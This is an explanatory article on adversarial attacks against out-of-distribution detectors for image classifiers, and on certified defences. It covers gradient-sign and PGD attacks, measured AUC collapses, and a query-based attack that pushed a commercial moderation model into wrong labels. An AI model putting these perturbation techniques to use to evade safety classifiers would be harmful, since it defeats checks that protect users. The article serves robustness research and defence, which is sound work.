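# Adversarial attacks on out-of-distribution detectors, and defences with certified guarantees

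## Out-of-distribution detectors, thresholds and small perturbations

A neural classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of those classes, so that a person or a cautious fallback can take over. Inputs of the kind the classifier learned to label are called in-distribution (ID). A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is below a threshold. Small deliberate changes to the input can push the score across the threshold, and some research tries to prove limits on how much any such change can move the score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name of the task to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper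 also introduced the simplest detector, which is still the usual baseline.

### A chimpanzee and ten classes

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein gave a photograph of a chimpanzee to several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. None of the ten labels fits a chimpanzee, but the classifier with ordinary training assigned one of them with high confidence.

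The reason lies in the last step of the computation. For an input $x$ the network produces one real number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)} + e^{f_2(x)} + \dots + e^{f_K(x)}}, \qquad \mathrm{Conf}(x) = \max_{k} p_k(x).$$

The second quantity is the confidence, which is the largest of the probabilities. The probabilities always sum to one, so any probability the network does not assign to "dog" for the chimpanzee image must go to the other nine classes. There is no output for "none of these". The closest substitute is an even split, 10% for each class, which gives the lowest possible confidence, $1/K$ for $K$ classes. Ordinary training does not teach the network to produce that split on unfamiliar images, because every training image has a correct class.

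Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all ten changes nothing. If nine logits are equal and the tenth is 2 higher, the confidence is 45%. A gap of 4 gives 86% and a gap of 6 gives 98%. Weak evidence for "dog" can therefore produce near-certainty if the evidence for every other class is weaker still. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the fast-growing exponential, and found that a model trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%.

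Most detectors leave the classifier's ten classes alone and add a separate test for OOD inputs. The alternative is to retrain the classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, objected that the possible OOD examples are unlimited, so retraining to cover them would take a lot of computation and might need a much larger network.

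The chimpanzee is OOD because of its label, and an unusual picture of a known class is not OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurred picture of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog.

### The threshold

Given a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{reject } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) < \tau.$$

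A high score means OOD for Zhang and colleagues but ID in most of the other papers. We flip the sign where necessary so that a higher score here always means "more like the training data".

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to choose $\tau$, which is to set it so that a high share of ID data, typically 95%, passes. This requires no OOD data. A 95% threshold fixes the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected at 5%, but the number of chimpanzees that pass depends on how well the score separates them from dogs.

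Two measures grade that separation. The AUC, also written AUROC, is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input has the higher score, so guessing earns 50% and perfect separation 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. Six made-up scores per detector are enough to pull them apart:

| | Three ID inputs | Three OOD inputs | AUC | FPR95 |
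|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 | 78% | 67% |
| Detector B | 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.97, 0.50, 0.40 | 78% | 33% |

Each row has nine pairs of one ID and one OOD input, and the ID input scores higher in seven of them. With only three ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.60. Detector A then accepts two of its three OOD inputs, and detector B accepts only one. A single low-scoring ID input lowers the threshold, and FPR95 depends on how many OOD inputs score above it.

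A detector can have a high AUC and still give OOD inputs far too much confidence, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier reached an AUC of 96% against handwritten characters from Omniglot, a dataset of other scripts, while giving those characters an average confidence of 86%. Both measures are also computed on unaltered inputs. Replacing each OOD score with the highest score an attack can find gives the adversarial AUC, and replacing it with a proven upper bound gives the guaranteed AUC.

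Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. This reversal doesn't affect AUC, but it does change FPR95, so FPR95 values are comparable only between papers that use the same definition.

### Where the score comes from

The baseline uses the classifier's confidence as the score. It needs no extra training, and it works better than one might expect from the 91% confidence on noise, because ID inputs usually score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUC of 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes.

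The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, take the logarithm of the softmax denominator,

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)},$$

which is the negative of what physicists call free energy. The link to confidence is exact: $\log \mathrm{Conf}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$. Confidence compares the top logit with the total, so the common height cancels, whereas energy rises and falls with it. In one of their examples a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number received confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, almost a tie, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the switch cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUC moved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on two of the six datasets it actually fell. Raw logits bring a problem of their own,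 as *TriScore* (2026) points out: some classes get systematically larger logits whatever the image, and its variant subtracts that average offset before computing the energy.

ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, keeps softmax and changes what goes into it. It divides all logits by a large temperature $T$ (1,000 in their main example), which flattens the probabilities, and it nudges the input a small step in the direction that raises the score:

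$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \mathrm{Conf}_T(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Conf}_T$ is the confidence at temperature $T$, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how each pixel value affects it. The nudge tends to lift ID inputs more than OOD inputs, which widens the gap. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 against cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection, dropped from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, and a deployed system rarely has such a sample. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a chimpanzee computes the same gradient and takes the same kind of step.

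Distance-based detectors go back one layer, to the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ from which the network computes its logits. The assumption is that OOD inputs land far from the training data in this feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

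$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_{c} \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where training data varies little. The formula is best suited to classes whose features follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, but Sun and colleagues found that the features they tested failed a statistical test for normality. Their alternative does not assume this shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, finds the $k$-th closest training example (the 50th for CIFAR-10), and uses the negative of that distance as the score.

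In their comparison on a single CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis and energy have nearly the same average FPR95, at 37.9% and 38.0%, but their AUCs are 86.5% and 93.1%. This is partly because Mahalanobis is uneven across datasets, accepting 9% of house-number images and 84% of scene photographs. Nearest neighbours does better than both, with an average FPR95 of 29.2% and an AUC of 94.6%.

### Training on outliers

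All of these scores can be read off a finished classifier. Outlier exposure changes the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues add a large set of example outliers, the training out-distribution, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z\,\text{outlier}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier $z$, which is lowest when all $K$ probabilities are equal. With ten classes, that minimum is 2.30, while an output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 4.15. The image experiments used a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$. After training, the detector still uses plain confidence, but the network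 has been trained to spread its probability across the classes on strange images.

For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. The average AUC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, against OOD datasets not used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and did not get better at detecting other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the filtered collection still contains pictures from CIFAR-10 classes, so some of the training lowers confidence on images the classifier should recognise.

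### Near and far, and the recurring datasets

Results depend heavily on whether a test uses near or far OOD data. Near OOD data resembles the ID data in content and style, while far OOD data differs in both and is normally easier to reject. If the ID data were photos of dogs, for example, a chimpanzee would be nearer than a handwritten 7. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues place CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still follows this split.

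The boundary is partly a convention. ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind Tiny ImageNet, has a thousand classes, and almost any image resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sort its OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead uses the log of the probability that an ensemble of classifiers mistakes OOD images for a given ID class.

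Better networks have improved near-OOD detection. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised the AUC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 85% to 96% with transformers pre-trained on a much larger image collection, though that collection probably included many of the "unknown" categories. Plain confidence still scores well below this, with *RankOOD* (2025) reporting 88% on the near-OOD group for CIFAR-10.

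The same few datasets appear throughout the literature on certified detection:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and size with 100 different classes; the standard near OOD test for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers, labelled by digit |
| MNIST | 28×28 greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
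| EMNIST letters | Handwritten letters in the style of MNIST; a hard test for digit classifiers |
| Restricted ImageNet | Larger photographs from ImageNet, with related labels merged into nine broad animal classes |

No detector can reach an AUC of 100% on some of these pairs. A handwritten "l" can be identical to a 1, so Bitterwolf and colleagues warn against expecting a perfect AUC on letters.

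### How small is a small perturbation?

An image is a list of $d$ numbers, each between 0 and 1. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3{,}072$. The perturbation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $x$ contains every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and two notions of distance are common:

$$\|z-x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i|, \qquad \|z-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (z_i-x_i)^2}.$$

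The $l_\infty$ ball allows every input value to change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time, while the $l_2$ ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to $\varepsilon$, however it is distributed across the values.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.01 for CIFAR-10, a hardly visible change of about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They use 0.03 for SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST, whose black-and-white digits are starker.

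The same radius allows very different perturbations in the two norms. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 0.01 reaches a corner of the $l_\infty$ ball, at $l_2$ distance $0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.55$. An $l_2$ ball needs that radius to contain the whole $l_\infty$ ball, but it then also contains images in which one colour value has changed by 0.55, more than half its range. Conversely, a guarantee for an $l_2$ radius of 0.1 covers an $l_\infty$ ball of radius only 0.0018, less than half a brightness step. Radii from papers that use different norms must therefore be converted before they can be compared.

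An attacker can aim for either error within such a ball. A score-raising attack searches the ball around an OOD input for the point with the highest score, so that the detector accepts it. A score-lowering attack searches the ball around an ID input for the point with the lowest score, so that the detector rejects it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, test both attacks and describe even current detectors as highly susceptible. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests of outlier exposure, score-raising changes of at most 0.01 per value reduced its AUC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 92.4% to 11.0%.

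## Why detectors that work on ordinary data fail on perturbed data

A change of 0.01 per colour value can lower AUC from 92.4% to 11.0% mainly because many small effects add up. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, each with a slight influence on the score, and an attacker who knows the direction of every influence can change the values so that their effects all move the score the same way.

### Many small influences

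Let $g = \nabla_x S(x)$ be the gradient of the score, a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each input value. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the score as a straight-line function close to $x$. In the $l_\infty$ ball each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, whatever the others do. The sum is largest if $\delta_i = \varepsilon$ wherever the slope is positive and $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every term then contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$, so

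$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[S(x+\delta) - S(x)\big] \approx \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |g_i| .$$

The step that reaches this maximum, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, is the fast gradient sign method.

Suppose a classifier gives the chimpanzee photograph a confidence of 0.30, with "dog" as the leading class. It is easiest to follow the log-odds of that class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which start at $-0.85$. Suppose also that the slopes of the log-odds have an average absolute size of 0.1, so that moving one colour value all the way from 0 to 1 would shift the log-odds by only about 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the attack adds

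$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 3.1 .$$

The log-odds rise to 2.2, which is a confidence of 0.90. Each value contributes only a small amount to this rise, about 0.001 on average.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the detector's confidence. If every slope has size 0.1 and a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.01, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift in the log-odds is $0.001 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.06$, which keeps the confidence between about 0.29 and 0.31. An adversarial perturbation shifts the log-odds $\sqrt{d}$ times as much, where $d$ is the number of inputs, or about 55 times here. A detector can therefore look stable in tests with noisy images and still be easy to attack.

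For an $l_2$ ball, the corresponding maximum is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. With the same slopes and an $l_2$ radius of 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.55 and the confidence reaches only about 0.43.

Real networks curve, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one after a few steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this by taking many short sign steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

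$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back into the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses the sign.

An input can be vulnerable even where the gradient of the detector's score is zero. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs, an unfamiliar image can make every unit in a layer output zero, which leaves the score flat around that image. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem particularly with OOD inputs. Because the score may rise steeply elsewhere in the allowed perturbation ball, they restarted their attack from several random points and also tried perturbations made against other models. They warn that their attacks may still overestimate the robustness of some methods.

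### Why OOD inputs are especially exposed

The sign step works on any differentiable function, including an ordinary classifier's output. Two further difficulties are specific to OOD detection.

One is that an OOD input has no correct class. To pass the confidence test, the chimpanzee can become a confident dog, a confident frog or a confident truck, because

$$\max_{z \in B} \mathrm{Conf}(z) = \max_{k} \; \max_{z \in B} \; p_k(z),$$

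where $B$ is the perturbation ball. A robust detector has to hold down all $K$ probabilities, while the attacker only needs to find one that gives way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, don't even choose a class in advance. Their attack lowers the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and so drifts towards whichever class is easiest to raise.

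An attack's success can depend heavily on which class it targets. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been trained on perturbed images with their correct labels (adversarial training). Starting from OOD photographs in the VOC12 collection and changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, they reached a randomly chosen target class 54.9% of the time. Success fell to 11.3% when the target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. An attacker who only wants the detector to accept the image has no reason to choose that harder target.

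The other difficulty is that outlier exposure trains the network only at individual images, not at the points around them. The loss for an outlier $z$ depends only on the probabilities at $z$. A network can assign exactly 10% to every class there, the best possible result, while its logits have steep slopes in different directions. A starting confidence of 0.10 corresponds to log-odds of $-2.2$, and adding the 3.1 from the earlier arithmetic raises the confidence to 0.71. Outlier exposure lowers the starting confidence, but its loss does not penalise steep slopes.

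The chimpanzee photograph shows the same thing in a real network. A network trained with outlier exposure gave the original photograph low confidence, as intended, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found an image within 0.01 of it on which the same network was overconfident. Their training set had 50 million outliers, and the network saw most of them only once. Each outlier constrains the score at only a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Their own method, GOOD, instead includes a bound on the score over the whole ball in its training loss.

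Protecting a classifier against perturbed ID images doesn't protect it against perturbed OOD images either. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, aiming for a random target class. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% from ImageNet photographs and 87.9% from random noise. They also tested an MNIST classifier trained with a provable method, which bounds the worst-case error around digits. Only 0.6% of perturbed digits reached the target class, but 72.1% of perturbed ImageNet pictures did, because the proof covered only the balls around digits.

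### Energy and distance scores use the same network

Replacing the confidence with another score changes which function the attacker climbs. The gradient of the energy score is

$$\nabla_x S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\nabla_x f_k(x),$$

an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. One backward pass through the network computes it, just as in training. In one respect the attacker's job is simpler than before, because raising all the logits together now works too.

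For the Mahalanobis score, let $c$ be the closest class and let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features $\phi$ with respect to the input values. Then

$$\nabla_x S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -2\,J(x)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Following this gradient moves the features towards the centre of a known class. The picture still shows a chimpanzee, but its features can move away from those of ordinary chimpanzee pictures. Following the gradient of the nearest-neighbour score similarly moves the features towards a stored training example, although the score has kinks where a different example becomes the $k$-th closest. Distance in feature space offers no protection if a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the features.

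### Measured attacks

*Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), cited by both Bitterwolf and colleagues and Stoica and colleagues, reported high-confidence predictions for unrecognisable images. It left open what happens when an attacker can make only slight changes to a recognisable OOD photograph. Sehwag and colleagues later studied this case on two CIFAR-10 detectors, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The detectors were ODIN, which uses temperature scaling and a small input perturbation, and a classifier trained to assign equal probability to every class on synthetic outliers.

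| Starting images | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Synthetic outliers, 8/255 | Synthetic outliers, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The table gives the share of attacked OOD images that each detector accepted. Without an attack, ODIN caught more than 78% of every OOD set. The low figures for Gaussian noise depend on the network. With a different architecture, ODIN accepted almost all the attacked noise images.

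The attack succeeded much less often against the classifier trained on synthetic outliers, at around 47%, but a better attack might do considerably more damage. The miss rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. With no limit, an attacker could replace the input with a photograph of a cat, which the detector should accept, so the search for a successful perturbation must have got stuck. The researchers suspected that uninformative gradients in the model were the cause.

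An attacker doesn't need access to the gradient. In the same work, Sehwag and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation model by estimating gradients from the scores it returned. They started with 30 harmless images, including handwritten digits and plain noise, that the model had labelled "safe". With about 3,000 queries on average, they altered the images so that the model placed them in each of the four other categories, such as "explicit" and "gore". The model was a classifier with no separate OOD detector, but the attack relied on the same weakness.

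Outlier exposure, which came out at about the same time, was no safer. Chen and colleagues perturbed both ID and OOD images, using only ten PGD steps and a radius of 1/255, or one brightness level. The share of OOD inputs accepted by a CIFAR-10 detector with outlier exposure rose by 95.5 percentage points.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a much longer search, with 500 steps and five restarts, and perturbed only the OOD images. These are their AUCs for CIFAR-10 before and after the attack, at a radius of 0.01:

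| OOD images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% → 13.0% | 92.4% → 11.0% |
| SVHN | 87.7% → 10.6% | 97.6% → 3.7% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 88.9% → 13.6% | 98.9% → 20.0% |
| Uniform noise | 90.8% → 56.4% | 98.7% → 75.7% |

Outlier exposure improves every AUC before the attack. After the attack, its AUC is slightly lower than that of ordinary training on CIFAR-100 and clearly lower on SVHN. SVHN, which consists of house-number images, is a far OOD set and normally among the easier ones to reject, yet it produces the lowest AUC in the table. Evidently, a detector can give ordinary ID and OOD images very different scores and still be easy to attack.

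The collapse is less complete for some other training sets. With SVHN as the ID data, an attack with a radius of 0.03 lowers the AUC against CIFAR-100 from 94.9% to 11.3% for a model with ordinary training, and from nearly 100% to 60.2% for one trained with outlier exposure. Training on outliers can therefore make an attack harder, but it doesn't do so reliably, and an AUC of 60% is still poor.

### What an AUC far below 50 means

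Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%, whereas an AUC of 3.7% means that the attacked house-number image scores higher than the unmodified CIFAR-10 image in 96.3% of ID-OOD pairs. The attack can reverse the ranking because it raises the confidence of the OOD images, while the ID images keep their original confidence. Sehwag and colleagues show the pattern in a CIFAR-10 example, where mean confidence is 0.99 for ID images, 0.53 for unmodified OOD images and 1.00 for OOD images after the attack.

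Flipping the detector to reject high scores doesn't work, because in normal use it would reject most dogs and accept most unaltered chimpanzees. Rejecting both very low and very high scores also fails, because the upper limit catches only attackers who raise the score as far as they can. An attacker can instead stop as soon as the score looks typical for a dog.

A detector that gives every image the same score is useless, but its AUC is 50% because ties count as half. Under such an attack, it therefore does better than a detector with an AUC of 3.7%. A detector's score helps in the worst case only if its AUC under attack exceeds 50%.

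### The same result for newer scores

Stoica and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with several detectors that can be added to a trained classifier. Two are newer than the scores described so far. GEN computes a generalised entropy from the softmax probabilities, and fDBD estimates how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes. The figures below are AUCs on CIFAR-10 under score-raising attacks with 40 PGD steps, averaged over six OOD datasets.

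| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| GEN | 56.9% | 24.1% | 3.5% |
| ODIN | 52.6% | 25.9% | 5.6% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |

At the largest radius, thresholds that accept 95% of ID images also accept at least 99.6% of attacked OOD images for all five scores. Energy falls as far as softmax confidence, which fits the gradient argument. The distance-based fDBD does better at every radius but is still well below 50% at 8/255. ODIN is slightly above softmax confidence on the right of the table. Stoica and colleagues attribute this small advantage to ODIN already nudging every input towards a higher score.

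The results at 2/255 look much milder than those of Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found AUCs near 13% for softmax confidence at a radius only slightly larger. The networks and OOD datasets differ, and the attack at 2/255 used 40 steps, while theirs used 500 steps with restarts. A weaker attack makes a detector's AUC look better.

Attacks that lower the scores of the CIFAR-10 images also work, reducing the AUC at 8/255 to 27.9% for confidence and 20.8% for energy. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the AUC for energy is lower under these attacks (2.1%) than under score-raising ones (5.2%).

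These results are easy to confuse with tests of attacks on the classifier. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on 16 detectors. The attacks alter an ID image until the classifier mislabels it, and the tests measure whether the detector flags the altered image. A picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog when the classifier labels it a frog, and Chen and colleagues argue that detectors should treat such images as in-distribution. A detector could do well on these tests and still accept an OOD image, such as one of a chimpanzee, that was altered to fool the detector.

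### Whether larger models have helped

Large pretrained models made near-OOD detection far more accurate on ordinary images. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether their better features are also harder to manipulate, using a large vision transformer pretrained on a broad image collection and then adapted to CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10, and the attack changed no pixel value by more than 1/255.

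| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

The CLIP model measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector built on it scores an image by its best match with a CIFAR-100 class name minus its best match with a CIFAR-10 class name. This detector needs no training on either dataset, but it was the easiest of the four to attack.

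The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, which removes the effect of features that every class shares. It is clearly the most robust of the four scores in this test, and averaging it over two models raised the AUC after the attack to 78.6%, from about 69% for either model alone. Against SVHN, most of the advantage disappeared, and the AUC was 43.2%, compared with 34.5% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Fort used only 30 gradient steps on 128 images. That is enough to show that the detectors can fail, but not that the relative score is safe.

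Much of the damage came from the size of the input. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32 × 32 originals and attacked the enlarged versions, which have 442,368 values. When he restricted the attack to the original pixels, the Mahalanobis AUC fell only to 93.1%. Each original pixel becomes a patch of about 12 × 12 pixels, which the restricted attacker must raise or lower more or less together, while an attacker working on the enlarged image can change each pixel separately, following the sign of each slope. The 93.1% figure applies if the attacker can change the image only before it is enlarged. A system that accepts large photographs directly is exposed to the full-resolution attack.

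Recent work on the underlying encoders suggests that the problem persists. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels. The small version coped well with blur, compression and loss of colour, but did very badly on every measure under a basic PGD attack. The larger versions did better on clean images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also describes CLIP as highly vulnerable to attack when it classifies images, and proposes a test-time defence. These results cover classification and related tasks, so they don't include an AUC for OOD detection, but a detector built on the same features inherits their sensitivity to small changes in the input.

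Few studies directly test newer CLIP-type detectors on perturbed data. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that more powerful image encoders improve detection on unperturbed data. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that work on OOD detection with such models mostly does not consider adversarial images. Scale has raised the AUC on ordinary images, but it is less clear whether it makes a detector harder to attack, because Fort's comparison changes the model, the resolution and the training data all at once, and its results at full resolution are not encouraging.

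The arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to language, since an attacker can't change a word by 0.01. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) treats machine-written text as the ID data and human writing as OOD. Its energy-based detector did very well on a benchmark of texts altered by paraphrasing, swapping synonyms and reordering sentences. These standard edits were chosen without using the detector's score, so they are more like random noise or blur on images than PGD. Image detectors usually withstand noise and blur too.

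## Stating the requirement and testing a detector against it

AUCs under attack are hard to compare because the tests use different rules. Chen and colleagues perturbed both ID and OOD images in the same test, with ten gradient steps and a radius of 1/255, and the AUC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% to 10.3%. Stoica and colleagues used 40 steps and a radius of 2/255 but perturbed only one side at a time, and the AUC was 57.8% when they raised the OOD scores and 68.4% when they lowered the ID scores. The networks and some of the OOD datasets also differ, but the rules probably account for much of the gap. When both images in a pair can be perturbed, each score has to move only part of the distance between them to reverse their order.

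### Four choices to make first

Before testing a detector, evaluators must decide which inputs the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge, and which score counts. Researchers disagree about whether the attacker should be allowed to change ID inputs, and the other three choices also have pitfalls.

Chen and colleagues define the requirement over all perturbations that leave the meaning of an image unchanged. No formula captures that set exactly, so they use a small $l_\infty$ ball instead. The ball has to be small because at a radius of 1 it would contain every possible image, including many that the detector should accept.

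A small ball also leaves out changes that an attacker might well make. Lorenz and colleagues include an attack that alters an 8×8-pixel patch of a CIFAR image by any amount, which is visible but leaves most of the picture untouched. Results don't necessarily carry over between norms either. When Bitterwolf and colleagues evaluated an earlier method's $l_2$-type guarantees on their own $l_\infty$ balls, the guarantees were vacuous. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only become brighter, and the attacker sometimes has less room than the full radius.

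A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the results. The white-box attacker is strictly stronger, so a good white-box test covers both. Keeping the weights secret is weak protection, since Sehwag and colleagues fooled a commercial model with about 3,000 queries. A certificate requires no assumption about what the attacker knows, because the proven bound holds at every point in the ball.

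The attack should target the score that the deployed system compares with its threshold, with all preprocessing included. The test also has to specify where the attacker can intervene. In Fort's experiments, the same detector was far easier to fool when the attacker could alter the enlarged image rather than the original pixels.

### The dispute over perturbed ID inputs

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, require robustness only around OOD inputs. An OOD input is far from every class in meaning, so an imperceptible change should never make it acceptable. They see no such clear rule for ID inputs. A dog photograph with a little camera noise is still ordinary, but other perturbations of the same size may make it highly atypical, and they think a detector could fairly reject the result. They also point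 out that making a classifier robust around ID inputs is known to reduce its accuracy, which discourages people from doing so.

Chen and colleagues require both directions, and their example is a self-driving car. If a small perturbation makes the detector accept a mailbox, the classifier may go on to label it a stop sign and trigger the wrong action. If a small perturbation makes the detector reject a real stop sign, the car may fail to stop. Their error measure gives the two failures equal weight:

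$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr_{x\,\text{ID}}\big[\min_{x' \in B(x)} S(x') < \tau\big] \;+\; \Pr_{z\,\text{OOD}}\big[\max_{z' \in B(z)} S(z') \ge \tau\big]\Big),$$

where $B(x)$ is the perturbation ball around $x$. The first term is the share of ID inputs that an attacker can get rejected, and the second is the share of OOD inputs that an attacker can get accepted.

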